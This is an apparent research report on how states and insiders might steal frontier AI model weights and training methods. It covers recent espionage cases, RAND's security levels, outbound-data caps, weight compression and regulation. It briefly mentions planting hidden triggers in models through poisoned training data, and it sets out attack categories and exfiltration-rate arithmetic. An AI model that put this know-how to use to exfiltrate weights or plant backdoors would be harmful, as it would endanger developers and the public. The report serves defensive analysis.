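No government seems to have received anything in this case. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it "very implausible" that anyone could have rebuilt Google's system from the 105 documents. The judge also found that Ding had never used them to build a product, according to a defence filing summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft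 Trial* quotes the description "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". An established Chinese chip designer might have made more use of the same documents.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

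On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in it. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) identifies the law the department used, which covers foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. The law allows sanctions on a company that benefited from a theft, without proof that a government also benefited. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'".

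### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The company believed the recorder had been there for about two days. On 9 October, the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the company dismissed him the same day.

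*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI Executive Conference Room* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. The engineer allegedly asked an office software tool where the executives sat and met, and someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous recorder. On 5 October he allegedly entered the conference room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag that also held his wallet and identity card.

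He has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has not been charged with working for a government, but prosecutors have suggested a connection. They told the court that he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said that the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and baby, and that a member of the Saudi military booked them another flight after the first was cancelled. His lawyers replied that the military member was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

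The tickets are suggestive, but they would be stronger evidence if prosecutors had shown why the government paid for them. In October a judge ordered the engineer held because he might flee. By 25 November he was out on bond, according to Combs (2026) in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). A recorder would be no use for stealing weights, but it could pick up algorithmic insights. The Justice Department says the room regularly hosted discussions of unpublished research. Nobody has said publicly what the device recorded or whether anyone else heard it.

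### Intrusions with no known state behind them

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the design of new technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the company has not published its evidence.

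*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed the existence of an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. The same day, a group of unauthorised users reached the model through access Anthropic had given a contractor.

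Those users could query the model, but their access did not include its weights, and Anthropic could end it. But Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview because of what a user could do with it. The model had found thousands of zero-days in widely used software, and even a few days' access might have been enough for someone to find several more. There is no public evidence that the group worked for a state or used the model to find zero-days.

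In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic said the agents had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or users' conversations. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules for outside researchers, which Cathedral denied.

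The two accounts differ more about how serious the breach was than about what happened. Salary records could help an intelligence officer decide which employees to approach, even though they would not help anyone build a model. The intruders in Google's network in 2009 seem to have used a staff directory to choose their targets.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

As of December 2025, there were no known confirmed thefts of a closed frontier model's weights, according to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by about 30 countries. None of the incidents made public since then is a confirmed theft of such weights.

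Some weights have leaked in less serious circumstances, where the developer had already given them to outsiders and nobody had to break into its systems. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral admitted that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of a model it had not released publicly, which its chief executive described as old. People were running both models within days of the leaks.

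The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A developer might not notice one, and the thief could run the stolen model in private for years. A developer that noticed might not announce it. OpenAI did not publicly disclose a 2023 intrusion into its systems for more than a year, until a newspaper reported it.

The distillation campaigns are mild evidence that the Chinese companies behind them did not have stolen weights. MiniMax would have had little reason to send 13 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts if it could have run Claude on its own machines. The campaigns don't show much about whether China's intelligence services have stolen weights, because those services might well keep a stolen model for their own hackers and analysts rather than pass it to a company whose products would reveal the theft.

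## How well AI developers can resist state attackers

The leading AI developers can probably keep most criminals away from their model weights, but not a capable and determined state. Anthropic has said this about itself, and outside reviewers reportedly reached a similar view of both Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. Most of the debate about this gap uses a scale RAND published in 2024, which grades attackers from OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity") and defences from SL1 to SL5 (for "security level").

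### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 people for *Securing AI Model Weights*. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry and two were experts on insider threats. The other 18 were 14 current and four former employees of frontier AI companies. These employees knew the systems better than almost anyone, but many would have to work under whatever restrictions they recommended.

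RAND used the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using other people's credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping, physical entry, suppliers, and the bribery or blackmail of staff. Physical entry is the largest category, with seven methods ranging from planting a small device to a military takeover.

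The OC grades describe individual operations rather than the organisations that run them. An intelligence service may run many OC4 operations a year but save OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Each security level should stop most operations at the OC grade with the same number.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular (OC1) | Ordinary cloud security, a second login step, access logs |
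| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions with them, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four layers |
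| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Complete network isolation except to serve users, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

To decide which measures belonged at which level, RAND asked the experts to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each attack method was for each grade of attacker. The experts were to imagine a single operation by the most capable attacker in the grade against an average technology company with SL1 protection. The operation counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, held workshops where the experts could debate them, and set aside opinions that known cases contradicted. The final scores are not true averages, because some experts gave only ranges or comments.

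Each security level had to include measures against any method that scored above 1 for the matching grade of attacker. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for attackers graded OC1 to OC3 but feasible for those graded OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those methods.

A low score applies to a single attempt, so the risk from repeated attempts can be much higher. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Attempts against the same defences are not really independent, but RAND's OC4 includes states that can run more than 100 such operations a year.

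The scores also do not measure how well the higher levels work. RAND chose the measures by consulting experts rather than by attacking systems built to each standard, and it describes the lists as a starting point.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

SL3 assumes that the attacker already has access he should not have, either because he is an employee or because he has taken over an employee's computer. People who work with the model therefore do so through software that carries out their requests without letting them copy the weights. Security staff watch for unusual behaviour, plant decoys, and hire an elite outside team to attack the company, giving the team access to the company's designs and code. They also check the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

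At SL4 the company relies on hardware instead of software at the most critical points. An intruder who controls a machine can switch off a program that limits outgoing data, but will find it much harder to defeat a limit built into separate hardware. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted in memory and the processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The company vets its investors, periodically tests its employees' integrity, and looks for zero-days itself. Its security team must include people who have dealt with intelligence agencies.

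SL5 requires the weights to be kept on a completely isolated network, in a room from which even authorised people cannot take much data. Hardware and software may come only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source. If something important breaks, staff may have to leave it broken rather than connect an outside device to fix it. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the equipment did not exist. It recommended developing a device that would hold a model the way banks' security modules hold keys, so that the model could answer questions but the device would never release the weights.

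SL5 makes an exception to isolation for models that are serving users. This exception covers many copies of a popular model, because its developer runs it in many places, and someone could steal any of those copies.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, less capable attackers and the measures in SL1 and SL2. They disagreed far more about physical entry, suppliers, spies and the most capable states. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

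This is partly because much of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. People without a clearance cannot check that claim, because those with one cannot publish the cases. RAND points out that attackers have got into American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, which makes the most optimistic view hard to defend, but those cases do not prove the most pessimistic one. The CIA, for example, lost its hacking tools partly through lapses, such as shared administrator passwords, that even SL1 is meant to prevent.

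The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggested that better interfaces would ease the problem, because most people who use a model do not need to read its weights.

Limits on outgoing data caused a "heated debate", and rough arithmetic shows why. A server that writes 1,000 tokens a second has to send out about four kilobytes of text a second. If hardware held it to that rate, a thief would need about eight years to steal a one-terabyte file. But a thief who controlled 1,000 such servers could send a different part of the file through each and finish in only three days. Such a limit could protect a research system with few users very well, but it is much less useful for a popular product.

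### Protecting what researchers know

An attacker can steal algorithmic insights without taking a terabyte of data. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to cover insights, describing 44 methods of attack and five "insight security levels". These levels add to the protection of the weights, but a company may choose different levels for the two. It might want level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

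The people consulted rated spying through human contacts and exploiting careless staff and procedures as highly feasible for all five grades of attacker. Even an amateur might hear a researcher explain a training method at a conference or read it from a screen, and technical controls can do little to prevent this.

The framework therefore relies mainly on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. This reduces the number of people who know a complete method and the number of computers that hold it. At level 3 the company sorts its information by sensitivity, divides its network and sets up an insider-threat programme. At levels 4 and 5 it may need isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, staff vetting to government standards, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

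Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights are worth this protection. A company could judge an insight by how soon a rival would make up the difference anyway. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given result halved every eight months on average. At that pace, a trick that saves 10% of the computing is worth about five weeks of progress, and one that saves half is worth eight months. Few single tricks would justify shielded rooms on this basis, though a rival who stole the whole collection could gain years.

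By July 2025 OpenAI had started to compartmentalise some of its work by "tenting" projects, so that only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarised a Financial Times report. Teams found it harder to work together and development slowed. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said, though the company later got better at giving people access only to what they needed. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that some of the difficulty and delay comes from compartmentalising badly and decreases with practice.

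### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, as saying they were "not even fully" at SL3, which was well below what they would need against China.

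Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not confirm the report. No reply from OpenAI has become public.

Anthropic's objection is partly fair, because much of SL3 concerns who can approve what, how staff reach the weights and what activity the monitoring records, and an outsider can see little of that. But an outside review could miss gaps as easily as good defences. A single grade is also crude, because RAND defined its levels for systems, not companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the reported grades apply to each laboratory as a whole. A developer might protect its research computers much better than a model running on someone else's premises.

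Anthropic has said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. Its August 2026 risk report covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Faisal writes that the report put both kinds of attacker "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards.

That exclusion also gives some support to Rosen's judgement. SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders may fall short of it, depending on whom it counts as sophisticated.

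Keeping a model private does not remove the risk of theft. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the same report disclosed a stronger model that Anthropic had no plans to release. That model's weights still sit on the company's servers.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a partly secret list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. By January 2027 it also wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees, intruders or its own models. But the roadmap also says that AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its deadline for the main security work is several months later.

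On 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is far too short to rebuild a data centre or vet a workforce. The delay could still be useful because the next model's weights do not exist until training starts, which makes this the safest time to fix the systems that will hold them.

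OpenAI has made some of the changes that the higher levels call for. By mid-2025 it blocked unapproved internet connections from its internal systems, kept some systems off outside networks altogether, and required fingerprint scans in sensitive areas. It has also reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). That fits RAND's advice about experience with intelligence agencies, but a company that has adopted only a few SL4 measures has not reached SL4, because an attacker can choose whichever route the company has neglected.

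The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. It recommends protection in line with SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are for the whole industry and do not show what protection Google has now. Under them, a model that could help build a biological weapon would get only SL2 protection, which RAND did not design to stop insiders.

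Many other developers have promised less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders for their unreleased model weights, but they did not specify a security level or a deadline.

### What stronger protection would cost

Nobody has published a credible estimate of what SL4 or SL5 would cost, and the expense may not be the main drawback. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what staff can see, all of which could slow research.

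Anthropic has run the most relevant public experiment. In spring 2026 it began to explore what its research would look like on an isolated network. In May it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also wrote that it was sceptical isolated networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed".

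By October the company had built a prototype of its main workflows under "extreme security practices", though without the matching physical security, and was running real workloads to see how much the practices would reduce productivity. It planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon, so the experiment seems to have reduced its doubts a little. It has not published the productivity figures, which would be more useful than any expert's guess.

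Restricting access to a model would hinder some work more than others. Someone who only asks the model questions can do so almost as easily through a restricted interface. A researcher who retrains a model, or studies its inner workings to find out whether it is safe, needs deeper access and would be hindered more. Very strict limits could therefore hold back some safety research as well as other work.

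Hardware takes longest to change. Developers that rent computers from cloud companies would need those companies to redesign parts of their data centres. SL5's rule about suppliers is even harder to meet, because almost all advanced AI chips come from a few firms with factories in Taiwan, and no AI developer could make its own from start to finish. A developer that wants SL5 in 2030 probably has to start on the buildings and suppliers now, before it knows whether it will need them. This is why RAND recommended starting the slowest work early.

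### Legal requirements and government help

No law in force in Europe or the United States requires an AI developer to withstand a state attack. The strongest rule is in the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

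OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary compliance code that requires developers to state which attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which is roughly SL3. The code also mentions "other expected threat actors", which could include states, but lets each developer decide which actors to expect.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure their unreleased model weights but sets no minimum standard. They must report a theft of weights to California only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a model and quietly use it without the developer having to report the theft. Anthropic (2026) proposed rules in June under which any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident. This definition is clearly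 better for dealing with state theft, because the authorities need to hear about a theft before anyone uses the model to hurt people.

The main argument for a requirement is that a developer pays for all of its security but suffers only part of the harm from a theft. A company that slows its research to reach SL4 also falls behind those that don't, and a spy can then steal a similar model from one of them. Google DeepMind makes this point in its framework. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA before becoming deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could provide much better security and that the law should require them to.

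But a government that demands protection against other states may have to provide some of it. Rosen wants the companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think some of the measures at the top two levels may be impossible without official help, since companies lack a government's powers to investigate job applicants. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where American regulations make plant owners defend against sabotage but do not require them to design for attacks by an "enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

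Officials could write a long checklist of security rules that AI developers follow without becoming much safer. The Pentagon had this problem with the contractors that hold its designs. For years it let them certify their own compliance with a federal standard that RAND also includes in SL3. Auditors found that many had not implemented it, but the Pentagon began to phase in outside assessments only in November 2025.

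Government help also brings the government closer to the models. An agency that tests a developer's defences will learn a lot about how to get past them, and the NSA and the CIA have both lost secrets. Vetting to government standards could exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies depend heavily. A developer outside the United States might reasonably worry more about American spies than Chinese ones.

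Governments could reasonably require something like SL3 now, because the experts largely agreed on what it should contain and the reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. A detailed legal list of measures for SL4 or SL5 would be premature while specialists still disagree about which ones matter most. It would be better to test security by having a government team try to steal a harmless file as large as a frontier model from the developer's servers, and to require the developer to fix whatever let the team succeed.

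## Which past patterns apply to AI models

Many people who work on AI security argue that a foreign state will steal a frontier model if none has done so yet. *lock down the labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, called a finished model "a large file on a computer" that China or anyone else could simply take. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thought Chinese intelligence services were "very likely" targeting American AI developers already. The argument has four premises:

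1. States go after the secrets they value.
2. A patient state attacker usually gets in.
3. Stolen weights would be useful to the thief.
4. The theft could go unnoticed for a long time.

If states want a model's weights, can reach them and can use them, a theft is likely sooner or later, and one may already have happened without the victim noticing.

### Do states want the weights?

States have usually targeted the technology they were trying to build. Soviet ministries ordered secrets from a list, and the Jiangsu hackers attacked an engine maker within weeks of Comac choosing an engine. China and Russia have both described AI as critical to their competitiveness, so their spies probably target it too.

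Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gives the best reason for doubt. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US government commission that China seems to have a different goal. American companies want the most capable model at any cost, whereas Chinese companies want the most users and give away cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. China blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 it had not bought any of the AI chips that the US had recently agreed to sell it. Its officials may also worry about depending on a foreign model, since researchers have shown that 250 documents in the training data can be enough to plant a hidden trigger.

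But what a government lets its companies buy is a poor guide to what its spies want. Lohn called China's incentives "mixed" and thought they were growing, because the best models had begun to give hackers an advantage. Anthropic was then restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and Lohn said China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. That slightly overstates the case, because unauthorised users had already reached the model through a contractor's access without obtaining its weights. AI developers also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found, which an intelligence service would want even if it had no interest in AI.

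The premise therefore looks sound for intelligence services and armies, and weaker for companies. It also applies to countries other than China. The NSA copied Huawei's source code and would presumably want to see an unreleased Chinese model.

### Does a patient attacker usually get in?

Google, RSA, Microsoft, the NSA and the CIA have all lost valuable secrets, and most of them knew far more about security than the average company. But a list of victims can't show how often attackers fail, because failed attempts rarely make the news. Lohn also points out that most major intrusions exploited basic lapses, such as default passwords or a missing second login step. A developer that avoided those lapses should do better than past victims.

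An intruder can get into a company's systems without reaching its most valuable files. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 did not reach its models, and neither did the AI agents that entered Anthropic's business systems in 2026.

However, the public record leaves out successes as well as failures. RAND found examples of states using new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. It also warned against judging a system by what it would cost to break into from scratch. An intelligence service that already has the tools and staff pays much less for each further operation. American agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, according to a newspaper report that RAND cites.

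AI may let attackers persist with even less effort. Companies rely on several layers of defence, none of which has to be perfect. Lohn thinks this approach fails against an AI attacker that keeps probing the layers and learns their weaknesses. In April 2026 Lohn considered the danger more hypothetical than real, but less than three months later AI agents spent four days breaking into Taiwan's government systems.

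On the evidence, a developer should expect a determined state to get into its ordinary networks at some point, and should judge its security by what the intruder could reach from there. Nobody knows how often such attempts fail, so it would be too strong to say that states usually get in, at least to the servers that hold the weights.

### How weights compare with earlier secrets

The value of a stolen secret depends on what else the thief needs to use it, whether the owner can revoke it, and how quickly it becomes outdated.

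| Secret | Size | What the thief still needs | Can the owner cancel it? | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft designs | Gigabytes | Engineers, materials, factories and years of testing | No | Decades |
| Login and signing keys | A few lines each | Access to the system they unlock | Yes, by replacing them | Until replaced |
| Hacking tools | Small files | Some skill and a target without the fix | Partly, by getting the flaw fixed | Months to years |
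| Training methods | From a sentence to a large body of code | Chips, data and engineers | No | Weeks to years |
| Model weights | About a terabyte or more | Chips to run them | No | Months |

Model weights are most like the NSA's lost hacking tools, which worked once copied. Losing weights is worse in one respect, because no update can make a stolen model stop working. A thief would face few of the difficulties that kept China from building a good jet engine for so long. China may also gain more from theft because it is close behind the leaders in AI. In East Germany, the sectors closest to West German productivity gained most from stolen information.

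The need for chips protects a model's owner against large-scale use of a stolen copy, but not against small-scale use. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight in a standard server could just hold a one-terabyte model, and a second server would provide spare memory for running it. An intelligence service could easily get two servers, especially since, according to Lohn, Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. Two servers would be enough for a team of hackers or analysts. A company with a hundred million users would need vastly more chips, which it would have to take from the limited supply it uses to train its own models.

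Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, suggest that a thief short of chips could distill a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer, as DeepSeek did with its own R1 model. The smaller models would lose some ability, but the victim could not see the thief's queries or cut off access, because the thief would be running the stolen model itself.

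Ageing limits what a thief gains from stealing a model. Covino and Delaney cited experts who put China seven to ten months behind, and in 2026 Lohn put the lag at about half a year. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. A stolen model would save its new owner roughly the length of the lag, minus the time the theft took. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft of weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", but that seems too high for a single model.

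Half a year can still matter a great deal. A service that ran a stolen model for three months could use it to find a stock of zero-days, some of which might stay useful long after the model was obsolete. And if models come to do most AI research themselves, a few months' lead could grow instead of disappearing.

### Could a terabyte leave unnoticed?

Model weights should be easier to guard than most earlier secrets. Boeing's designs were spread across many machines and suppliers, whereas a frontier developer has only a few important models, stored on known servers. The files are also so large that copying them should be easy to notice.

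A rough calculation shows how far size alone would help. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. At the average rate of APT1's largest known theft, about 21.4 gigabytes a day, copying it would take:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 21.4 gigabytes a day ≈ 47 days

A patient thief could copy the model despite the size of its files. Mandiant found that APT1 kept its access for 356 days on average, which would be long enough to copy the model seven times. The median for espionage in Mandiant's latest figures is 122 days, which would still be long enough for two copies.

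The example is only a guide. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, and one stored at two bytes per parameter would take twice as long to transfer. The 47 days also exclude the time needed to reach the weights, which might be much longer. APT1's victims mostly weren't checking their outgoing traffic. At about four bytes a token, 21.4 gigabytes is more than five billion tokens of text. That should be easy to notice on a research server used by a few dozen people, but a popular chatbot may send out more than that on an ordinary day.

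### Why limits on outgoing data help

A hard limit on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the intruder, whereas an alarm works only if it detects the theft and someone acts in time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore calls for hardware that caps the flow of data out of the area holding the model weights.

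A cap on outbound data protects a model if copying it takes longer than the model stays worth stealing. At 2.7 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take about a year, by which time the thief could probably download an equally good one for free. The same cap would still let out nearly 700 million tokens of text a day, which is ample for a research group.

The SL5 standard acknowledges that the method fails if the model is not much larger than the data that has to leave. It suggests putting systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area, so that only their results leave. *Haiku to Opus* proposes a stricter arrangement for the most capable models, which would give only very short answers to a weaker model outside that would write the full reply. This might suit a model that a developer considers too dangerous to release, but users would probably notice the difference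 in quality.

A limit on how much data can leave the network doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A model's size also protects it less than it appears to. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed much further than developers had assumed, so a developer should set its limit well below what the file size suggests.

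### Are there easier ways to get the same thing?

A state might not bother to steal weights if it could get most of the benefit more easily. The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation has significantly shortened Chinese companies' development times and cut their costs. Distillation is also legally safer than a break-in. Lohn told the commission that it was unclear whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage covered distillation. Open-weight models are free and less than a year behind the leading models. China also recruits researchers from abroad, with money and sometimes with pressure, and Lohn thinks American policies that put off foreign scientists have helped China do this.

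These routes probably make theft unnecessary for most companies. A company that wants a good chatbot can download a model, train it further on another model's answers and hire someone who has done this before. It would gain little from stolen weights and might face sanctions if anyone found out.

Distillation and hiring researchers don't provide everything a state might want. Distillation doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't use. A hired researcher may know how a model was trained but can't reproduce it without a great deal of computing power. The Soviet Union was in a similar position. Most of the documents it collected were unclassified, but it still relied on spies for the majority of the items it valued most.

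### Why unreleased models may be the better prize

AI developers usually test a model for months before they release it, and they never release some models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a country that wants to reach the frontier, rather than follow closely behind it, has to steal models before their release. A thief who waits for the release loses several months of an already short lead.

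Such a model may also be unusually useful. Covino and Delaney are particularly concerned about models that help with AI research or produce training data, since a thief could use them to build the next generation of models. That would take more than two servers, because testing new training methods uses a lot of computing power. China could find the chips if it considered the model important enough, but it would have to divert them from other uses.

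*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers an unreleased model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. This is plausible, since fewer servers need a copy and the developer can limit outgoing data much more strictly, but the limits only help if someone applies them. In July 2025 an employee of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. The leak gave access to the models, not their weights, but it shows that outsiders can gain access to a model its developer has kept private.

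### Why training methods may be better still

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between the immediate ability that weights provide and the "generative advantage" of an algorithmic insight, which a thief can apply to one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and made chatbots much more useful. Someone who stole the method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

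For a country short of chips, stolen methods could be worth more than any single stolen model. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a developer a full year behind in its methods that stole all the ones it lacked would gain about as much as if it had tripled its chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), goes further and says algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, but still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

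Developers act as if their methods were valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Any company might do this for ordinary commercial reasons, but METR was publishing a written assessment rather than code, so Anthropic evidently thought that even a description could help a rival.

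Limiting outgoing data does not prevent the theft of an insight that can be explained in one phone call. Companies may also be making insights harder to guard. Lohn points out that businesses are writing down what their experienced engineers know so that AI agents can use it, which removes some of the protection the knowledge had when it was tacit. An AI developer whose agents do much of its programming presumably has an unusually complete record of this knowledge.

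Still, some insights are not worth an operation to steal, because they give an advantage for only a few weeks before a rival finds the same thing. An army that wants better hacking tools this year should prefer to steal the weights, while a large developer with its own chips should prefer the methods. China has several such developers.

### What silence proves

In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, relayed an insider's account of a security official at a leading AI developer. The official had told a colleague that the company was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its own had appeared in China. The Washington Times (2024) published the story without naming the company. The account is third-hand, so the official may have been more careful than it suggests, but the reasoning is common enough to be worth testing.

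Suppose the official had begun by thinking there was a 30% chance that someone had stolen a model. A company that stole one would want to sell products based on it, so say that outsiders would have spotted a copy 80% of the time. If nobody has seen one, the chance of a theft falls to:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

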